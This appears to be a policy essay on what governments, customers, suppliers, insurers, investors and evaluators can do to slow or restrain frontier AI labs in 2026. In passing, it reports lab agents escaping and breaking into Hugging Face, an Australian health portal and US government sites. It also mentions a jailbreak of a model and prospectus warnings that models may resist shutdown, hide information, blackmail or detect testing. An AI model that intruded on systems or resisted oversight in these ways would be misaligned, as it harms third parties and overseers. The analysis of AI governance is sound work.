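A national regulator can interrupt an AI service in its own country, as Italy's did in 2023. At the end of March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, citing privacy law and the lack of age checks. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for Italian users. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

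The order worked quickly and led to real concessions. But Italians could get around the block with software that disguised their location, and Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, remained available. OpenAI's researchers in California carried on as before. The Italian regulator's authority covered the processing of Italians' data, so it could restrict the service but had almost no power over the development of the next model.

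A foreign rule can sometimes change a model for everyone, because a lab may find it simpler to offer one version worldwide than a separate one for Europe. The law firm Slaughter and May says Anthropic made a change globally to comply with EU rules. This route is promising for requirements such as better testing or monitoring, but much less so for a halt, because a lab facing a European ban could sell the model elsewhere.

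### Why governments hesitate to use these powers

The EU has the most bargaining power, because a lab that left would lose a lot of revenue from a market of about 450 million people. It can also use laws other than the AI Act. In August the Commission brought ChatGPT under the stricter tier of its online safety law, which allows fines of up to 6% of global revenue, twice the AI Act's maximum, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). But the size of the EU market also turns any penalty into a trade dispute. After the EU announced an €890 million competition fine against Google, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", Soares reports. A request for information is much less likely to provoke him than a ban on an American lab's best model.

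A ban would also hurt Europe, because it depends on American models. Europe has capable AI companies, such as Mistral in France, but The Decoder says it has no frontier lab. If the Commission withdrew a leading model, European businesses would lose a tool they rely on. Their security teams would lose it too, while attackers might still have access to something similar. Virkkunen told reporters that the most important task was to build European models faster, so that Europe would not depend on American or Chinese ones. Having its own models might eventually make Europe more willing to ban a foreign one, though the Commission would then also have European labs to protect.

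The location of compute matters most for training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in a sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. Other governments have few large training runs within their borders to inspect or switch off.

New data centres could give Australia a little more power over the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both have partnerships with proposed Australian data centres that are awaiting government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Canberra could attach safety conditions to its approval, and it has already refused to exempt the labs from copyright law. But Albanese also wants the investment, and a company that dislikes the conditions can build in another country. The Straits Times' *OpenAI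 Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that he told the United Nations in September that "we can’t ignore AI or prevent it". Days earlier, Australia had joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call for control of frontier models, which makes sense because it has little power to control them alone.

Britain is similarly constrained because it wants American investment and its institute relies on the labs' goodwill for access. If it threatened to block a model, it could lose the information it would need to justify the block.

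China has large data centres and doesn't depend on American models, so it is freer than the other governments to stop a lab. It does depend on advanced chips that the US government restricts, and it is trying to catch up. A halt in America would help it do that, but stopping its own labs would mean losing progress it badly wants.

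## What can customers, cloud providers and chip makers refuse?

Labs depend heavily on business customers for revenue and on suppliers for chips and rented data centre capacity. These companies can't tell a lab what to do, but they can stop dealing with it, which could be a strong threat. But the customer that pushed a lab hardest in 2026 was the Pentagon, which wanted fewer limits on the model.

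### What customers can see

A business that buys access to a hosted model can read the model's system card and usually ask for an outside auditor's report on how the lab protects data. It can also test the model on its own work. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable showed that such tests can find real flaws. But a customer learns what happened during training and internal deployment, where OpenAI's agents escaped, only if the lab or someone else discloses it.

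Incidents on a company's own systems are another source of evidence, if the company notices them. Hugging Face detected its intruders itself, but the Australian government missed the agent on its Medicare portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had failed to detect the breach. Other victims may have missed subtler intrusions. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, OpenAI's agents used exposed passwords to enter online services and got around paywalls. Some of the affected organisations may not have been OpenAI customers, in which case they would have had no contract to cancel.

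### How easily customers can leave

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprises that pay by usage, and many of them can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing and owes much of that no matter how little its customers buy. If several large customers left at once, its finances would soon suffer.

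Customers would have to act together, though, because no single one provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The five biggest provided about a quarter, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Anthropic is also offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. A customer who takes the discount would be wise to negotiate the right to be told promptly about serious safety failures and to leave after one.

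Leaving also disrupts the customer's own work. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Zapier sells automation tools, so it benefits from this worry, and executives may misjudge a situation they haven't faced. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software firm Avantra, told ITPro that when Fable was withdrawn in June, teams that had planned for any model to disappear "barely noticed", while the rest had to scramble.

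There are no known reports of a large customer suspending or replacing a lab because of the 2026 incidents. A company could do this quietly, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that none did. An Associated Press story on OpenAI's September halt, published by Arab News as *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, mentions pressure on the labs from lawmakers and technology experts but not from customers.

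Anthropic's sales figures also suggest that customers had other priorities. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter but only 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in the first month of the third quarter. If thezvi is right, some customers moved towards the lab with the worse safety record that summer because they preferred its product.

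Some customers protested in 2026, but their aim was to get a model back. Legion LegalTech sued the government over its lost access to Fable, and the cybersecurity executives who signed the June open letter wanted officials to lift the controls.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. It did not allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" without those restrictions, and Anthropic refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

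The Pentagon went further than an ordinary customer, which would have let the contract lapse. On 3 March 2026, it formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The ban on contractors was much the stronger measure because it restricted what Anthropic's other customers could buy. Some contractors might drop Claude entirely, since it is unclear whether the ban covers uses that only indirectly support a military contract, such as an accounting tool.

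The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside one designation because the statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", which didn't fit a company openly enforcing its contract terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

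The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

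On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the ban stands. It covers work for the Pentagon but not for the rest of the federal government.

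The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an army shouldn't depend on software whose maker can decide what it will do. But the ruling gives labs a reason to keep less control over their models. The judges gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. According to *National Law Review*, this reasoning could let officials designate a software supplier merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A lab needs the same ability to withdraw a dangerous model, and a lab that keeps it could lose government business.

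The designation was a less impressive display of buying power. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the contract was worth only a little over 1% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. The company's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Anthropic's models. It used them in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

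Other federal buyers may make similar demands. Mondaq reports that by the summer the government had proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys as it chooses. A buyer could use the same kind of clause to demand more safeguards, such as a test before each release, but the government, the largest buyer in the world, was asking for fewer.

### What cloud providers could withhold

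Cloud providers could interrupt training, which most governments can't do. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the cost of serving customers. A provider that took back its servers would slow work on the next model, even if nobody outside the lab knew what the model could do. It could also stop reselling a lab's existing models. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in that period, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

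A cloud provider knows how much computing a lab rents, but it doesn't normally know what the lab's safety tests found. If the lab's AI agents escaped, the provider would probably find out from the news, or because the agents attacked its own systems.

Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to others, which seems to describe agents breaking into other companies fairly well. Labs negotiate their own contracts, however, and those terms may be different. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, after about a day's notice. But Parler was a small customer, and Amazon didn't own part of it.

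The main suppliers of Anthropic's computing have much more to lose:

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | The supplier's other interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through 2036 | Owns about 9% of Anthropic, resells Claude, makes competing models |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Has invested in Anthropic, resells Claude, owns Google DeepMind |
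| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Has agreed to invest in Anthropic, resells Claude, makes competing models, owns part of OpenAI |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029, cancellable | Makes the competing model Grok |

Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so they would still be paid if Anthropic chose to pause training. A provider that refused to serve Anthropic could lose those payments and face a claim for breach of contract. It would also lose its fees for selling Claude, which came to about 16 cents on each dollar of sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis, *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026).

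Amazon's conduct in June fits these incentives. It reported the jailbreak to Anthropic and then to officials, which let the government make the decision and take the blame. Microsoft has also used its position to keep a lab going. In 2023, its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped defeat the board.

But competition might give a supplier a commercial motive to restrict a lab. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the big cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Safety would be a respectable excuse for such a restriction. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a supplier refused because it was concerned about a model or because it wanted to sell a different one, and antitrust authorities would probably ask.

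### Musk's claim to a kill switch

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found no such clause in the press release and couldn't establish whether the contract had one. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

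Musk may not need such a clause. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that either side can cancel the agreements on 90 days' notice once their initial terms end, in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore take the capacity back without proving that Claude had harmed anyone. But it couldn't do so before April 2027 under those terms, and three months' notice is far too slow for an emergency. Musk also gave a commercial reason for the short lease, saying SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing became "super tight", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*.

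SpaceX is also becoming dependent on this income. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting computing to Anthropic and Google, and that Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Musk changes his mind often, so he could suddenly withdraw the capacity, but I expect his reasons would have more to do with money or rivalry than with inadequate safeguards.

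Even then, Anthropic could move some work to its other suppliers. It has contracts with at least six companies and has started leasing chips directly, so a single refusal would more likely delay its training than end it. A refusal would do much more harm to a smaller lab with only one supplier.

### What chip makers could withhold

A chip maker's refusal works more slowly. Nvidia can decline to sell more chips, but it doesn't run the data centres where its existing chips are installed. Labs also rent many of their Nvidia chips from cloud companies. To keep chips from one lab, Nvidia would have to persuade its largest customers not to rent to that lab, or attach conditions to every sale. Refusing might delay a training run planned for next year, but it wouldn't stop a model that is misbehaving today.

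Nvidia has the same conflict of interest as the cloud providers. In November 2025, Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, a Bulgarian news report. Nvidia's share was up to $10 billion. Some of what Anthropic spends on computing comes back to Nvidia as chip sales, so a lab that trains less is bad for Nvidia as both an investor and a seller.

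Google and Broadcom supply another kind of chip, the TPU, and Anthropic expects to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Such long lead times give suppliers plenty of time to ask for safety conditions before they deliver, but none of these companies is known to have done so.

### Can insurers make AI too expensive to use?

Insurers have a clearer incentive to prevent harm than cloud providers or chip makers, because they lose money when an AI system they cover causes it. They can charge more, demand evidence of safeguards, or refuse to cover the risk.

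So far, many insurers have moved towards refusing to cover AI risks. Late in 2025, W. R. Berkley, Great American and AIG asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Berkley's would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI from some kinds of liability policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI.

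Insurance exclusions for AI mainly affect businesses that use it. A hospital or law firm without cover might avoid using AI agents for important work, which would reduce a lab's sales a little. But a blanket exclusion applies no matter how careful the lab is, so it gives labs no reason to improve. Armilla, a specialist firm that sells AI cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, takes a more promising approach. It assesses a model before insuring a customer against the model's failures, so a better model could be cheaper to insure.

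An insurer has less influence over the lab itself. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could pay most claims without insurance. Neither Anthropic nor any private insurer could pay for a true catastrophe. Insurance would matter much more if the law required a lab to have it before training or releasing a model, just as American nuclear plants must have financial cover before they can operate. An insurer's refusal would then block the training or release.

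### Does the market reward safety?

Amodei believes competition can make labs safer. In his "Race to the Top", a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market-like forces then push its rivals to copy it. His main evidence comes from recruitment. In November he said only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. A year earlier he was more confident about customers, arguing that companies want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

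He is partly right, because some safety problems are also product problems. A bank doesn't want an agent that ignores its instructions or lies about what it has done. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over faults of this kind, which customers would probably have complained about. But a customer gains very little when a lab protects its weights from thieves or waits 14 days before using a new model for research. Those measures protect everyone, including people who buy from a rival, so no individual buyer has much reason to pay for them.

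The spread of cheap open-weight models is a harder test for Amodei's argument. Open models' share of text traffic on Vercel, an American platform for software developers, rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Large companies also use open models for some tasks. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He said Airbnb used it because it was good, fast and cheap, and didn't mention its safeguards.

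Traffic exaggerates the shift, though, because customers use a cheap model more freely. Anthropic still took almost two thirds of the money spent on Vercel in August. Companies may be paying extra for a careful lab when the work matters, or they may be paying for the best programming model. Nobody can separate the two explanations while the same company offers both, but Anthropic's weaker third quarter favours the second, because customers' opinion of its models had changed while its reputation for safety hadn't obviously done so.

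Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A lab that held back new models for six months would be asking customers to accept older models than the ones they mostly pay for now, while the best open models trail the closed ones by only about four months.

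Cutting off a model may also change what customers buy. A company that lost Fable overnight has good reason to keep an open-weight model ready, since no lab or government can withdraw it. Vercel's figures cover the months before and after the June order, but falling prices may be enough to explain the change they show.

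## Can investors make a lab slow down?

Amazon, Google and Nvidia both supply Anthropic and own shares in it, so they might press it as owners even if they wouldn't cut it off as suppliers. The public has also been able to buy shares since Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. But almost none of these owners can give the company orders, because its founders and its trust hold the deciding votes.

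### What rights investors have

Ordinary shareholders elect a company's directors, who can dismiss its managers. Large early investors often negotiate a seat on the board, and they can attach conditions to their money. Shareholders in a listed company can also propose resolutions at the annual meeting, sue over misleading statements, or sell. Most of these rights are much weaker when somebody else has control:

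| Means | Effect when founders, a trust or a parent company hold control |
| --- | --- |
| Voting shares | Other shareholders can't win a contested vote |
| Board seats | An investor's director can ask questions and object, but the others can outvote them |
| Funding conditions | Strong for as long as the lab needs the money |
| Shareholder resolutions | Publicity; most are only advisory even if they pass |
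| Lawsuits over disclosure | Can win compensation after a loss, but rarely a halt |
| Selling | A lower share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares |

Investors have had the most success influencing labs by attaching conditions to funding. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, on terms that could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure its business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October. An investor could also demand an outside safety review before each payment, but SoftBank wanted OpenAI to be more attractive to investors. The investors who pressed OpenAI to take Altman back in 2023 had no board seats either, but they had influence because the company and its staff wanted their money.

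Anthropic now depends less on new investors. It had about $230 billion in cash after its listing and has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Lenders can also set conditions, and thezvi notes that the company's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. But with that much cash, Anthropic can afford to refuse a loan whose terms it dislikes.

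### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion by selling shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The total makes the listing the biggest in history, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

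Press reports disagree about what Anthropic is worth because they count different shares. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the value at that close at about $1.27 trillion for the shares then outstanding. The fully diluted value, which includes shares that staff and others may receive later, is $1.75 trillion.

Public shareholders can't elect any of Anthropic's directors without the founders' agreement, because the trust elects most of the directors and the founders can use their votes to decide who fills the other seats. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company belonging to seven of the founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any four of the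 seven can decide how to cast those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

The largest outside investors have even less say. Amazon owned nearly 15% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 13%, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Both hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes. If Amazon sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally turn into Class A shares, and the buyer could vote.

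This structure could make a pause easier, because the founders can let the share price fall without worrying that shareholders will dismiss them. It also means shareholders can't stop the founders from going ahead with a dangerous model. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule even the trust.

Shareholders have one unusual right because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to make its directors balance profit against the public benefit. That is a tiny stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Winning would be much harder than qualifying to sue, because directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. A shareholder who thought Anthropic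 was too cautious could also sue.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown, hide information or resort to something like blackmail.

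Some less dramatic passages are more useful for judging Anthropic's safeguards. In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic acknowledged that models may notice when it is testing them, which makes the tests less reliable (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also said that AI-assisted research could advance beyond its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Anthropic might also discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify" the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

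NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic told investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that hurt shareholders in the near term, though it did not promise any delays. But Anthropic also said that new models drive its revenue and that a lab has to keep bringing out overlapping releases to stay at the frontier, as Wang and Soni report. Based on the October filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. That conclusion was slightly too strong, since five weeks later Anthropic announced the six-week delay to pretraining.

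On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the models are safe. He added that the company would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His statement is firmer than anything reported from the prospectus, but Anthropic itself decides how much confidence is enough.

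A lab that warns investors frankly about its risks is harder to sue over disclosure. Investors can recover losses if a prospectus was false or misleading about something important, but a shareholder who has read Anthropic's warnings about models resisting shutdown can hardly claim that the company hid the danger. A suit would have a better chance if a company described a problem as possible when it had already happened. In 2024, Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to shareholders who accused it of concealing a security flaw in its Google+ social network. Such a suit might make a lab more honest about its incidents, but its direct result would be a payment to shareholders after the event.

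The reported size of Anthropic's computing commitments grew as the listing approached. An early figure was at least $518 billion over ten years, about 80% of which could not be canceled, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. The October filing put the total at up to $750 billion, including leased chips, according to Kahn. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports that an amendment in early November raised it to about $895.4 billion. These totals don't all cover the same contracts, so the differences aren't simply new spending. About $70 billion of the $895.4 billion was due within 12 months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

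### What would a delay cost a shareholder?

The Common Dreams article argues that these commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that Anthropic's own safety researchers recommend. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly expect that investors who have bet on speed will not let the labs slow down. A rough calculation can show how much of this pressure comes from the computing bill itself. It uses these assumptions:

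- Anthropic pays the $70 billion in equal instalments over a year and can't avoid 80% of it, or $56 billion. (The 80% comes from the earlier, smaller total.)
- A delay leaves half of this computing idle, while the other half serves customers or does other research.
- The company is worth $1.27 trillion.
- One investor has all their wealth in Anthropic, while another has 2% there and the rest spread across the economy.
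- A catastrophe would wipe out everything that either investor owns.

During a six-week delay, Anthropic would pay about $6.5 billion ($56 billion × 6/52) and waste half of it. If the waste equals a fraction *c* of the company's value, and an investor keeps a fraction *w* of their wealth in Anthropic, the delay costs that investor *w × c* of their wealth. It is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than *w × c*.

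| | Six weeks | Six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unavoidable computing payments | $6.5 billion | $28 billion |
| Payments for idle computing | $3.2 billion | $14 billion |
| Cost as a share of the company's value (*c*) | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| Reduction in risk needed, all wealth in Anthropic | 0.25 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Reduction in risk needed, 2% in Anthropic | 0.005 percentage points | 0.022 percentage points |

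The diversified investor should accept a delay that brings one fiftieth of the safety benefit the concentrated investor needs. Leaving computers idle for six weeks is a small loss even for the concentrated investor.

If a six-month delay also let rivals take customers worth a tenth of Anthropic's value, the cost would rise to about 11% of the company's value. The concentrated investor would then need the risk to fall by about 11 percentage points, and the diversified one by 0.22 points. The diversified investor probably also owns shares in some of those rivals, and so would recover part of the loss.

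Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, according to Common Dreams. If that outcome were as bad as the catastrophe in the example, a six-month delay would only have to cut the risk from 25% to about 24.78% to satisfy the diversified investor, even after counting the lost customers. Nobody knows whether a delay would cut the risk by that much, and it might not cut it at all if other labs carried on. The computing contracts are probably a smaller obstacle to a pause than the fear of falling behind.

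### What shareholder resolutions have achieved

Investors in the large listed technology companies have mostly used resolutions on AI to ask for information or better oversight. In 2024 they voted on such proposals at four companies that build or host frontier models:

| Company | What the resolution asked for | Approximate support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |
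| Meta | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
| Amazon | A board committee on the risks of AI | 10% |
| Microsoft | A report on the risks of how it obtains AI training data | 36% |

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, so if he opposed the resolution, it won more than two fifths of everyone else's, a stronger result than the total suggests. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so 36% is a serious protest, but that resolution concerned the sources of the company's data rather than dangerous abilities. None of the four resolutions would have stopped a company from developing or releasing a model.

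Resolutions have since become easier for companies to avoid. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, announced that they would stop reviewing most companies' decisions to leave a resolution off the ballot for the season ending in September 2026. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing must hold at least $25,000 worth for a year before proposing a resolution, so a vote there is unlikely before 2028.

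Activist shareholders can still identify an expensive problem early, but at Meta they couldn't make Zuckerberg deal with it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns.

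### Do investors want caution or speed?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value, about 60 times the cost of idle computing in the example above. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) links the rise to the news.

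One day's trading in a share that had been listed for less than two weeks is weak evidence that investors like caution. They may have been reacting to something else, or have expected the delay to cost Anthropic very little. But the price rise is some evidence against the idea that investors automatically punish a lab for slowing down.

Investors reacted very differently in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman and Musk agreed. AI shares fell sharply, according to the Swedish Dagens PS news report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. Both reactions make sense if investors can tolerate a short delay at one lab but expect an industry-wide slowdown to reduce profits everywhere, including at chip and data-centre companies.

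Diversified owners have two good reasons to want caution. A catastrophe would damage everything they own, and a smaller accident at the least careful lab could lower the value of their stakes in all the others. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm.

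The same fund also depends on the AI boom. The New Republic reports that AI shares accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026. The fund's managers usually have to justify this year's returns, and they rarely vote for caution. Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social resolutions it considered at American companies in the year to June 2024.

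Share prices are also a poor guide to the worst risks. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A trader who correctly predicted human extinction could never collect the profit, so there is little reason to expect prices to reflect the danger. Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much the company harms other people. The argument about diversified owners is therefore right about what they should want, but it is a poor prediction of how their fund managers will behave.

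### Should Congress postpone AI listings?

Before Anthropic listed, the Common Dreams article proposed that Congress ban share offerings by frontier labs until a licensing law had passed. To list, a lab would then need a federal licence, independent testing before deployment, and enough insurance to cover plausible harms. Officials could pause training or deployment, and computing contracts could not override a pause. Companies that had already listed, such as Alphabet, would also need a licence for their frontier work.

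Congress has set precedents by requiring railways and electric utilities to get regulators' approval before issuing shares. The SEC has no comparable power over AI. Under current law, it can delay an offering but can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The article proposed that the SEC at least delay Anthropic's listing until the company disclosed who would pay for a catastrophe and whether its computing contracts allowed a safety pause without penalty. No licensing law was in place when Anthropic listed.

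The main worry behind the proposal is that once tens of millions of households own a lab through their pensions, they may oppose any law that would lower its value. The fall in AI shares in September gives this worry some support. Although founder control would protect Anthropic's managers from angry shareholders, these households could still vote against members of Congress who backed such a law.

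One argument for listing is that it forces a lab to tell the public more. Anthropic's prospectus revealed the size of its computing commitments, the founders' voting power and the company's dependence on new models. In an amendment, Anthropic also stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Unlike a private lab, a listed one has to keep reporting to the stock market, and must normally disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

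But securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to shareholders, which isn't always what matters to everyone else. The draft that Wang and Soni describe doesn't disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, though the company said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. As the Common Dreams article objects, a warning in a prospectus does nothing for members of the public who never chose to take the risk.

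Postponing the listing wouldn't have slowed Anthropic much either. It had raised $141 billion privately by the end of June and still had most of it. The most useful part of the proposal would work without a ban. Congress could require every large computing contract to allow a safety pause without penalty, whether or not the lab has listed. Amazon and the other suppliers would then bear some of the cost of a pause, and would presumably charge more for their computing.

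## What can evaluators, campaigners and courts do?

Most shareholders know only what a lab discloses, but a few independent evaluators now work inside the labs and see much more. METR, a California nonprofit, has had some of the deepest access, though it can't order a lab to do anything. Campaigners see less than evaluators, but they have blocked some data centres. A judge can issue a binding order to a lab if someone with legal standing asks for one.

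### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 members of staff and examined test scores for unreleased models, along with figures on compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

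In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

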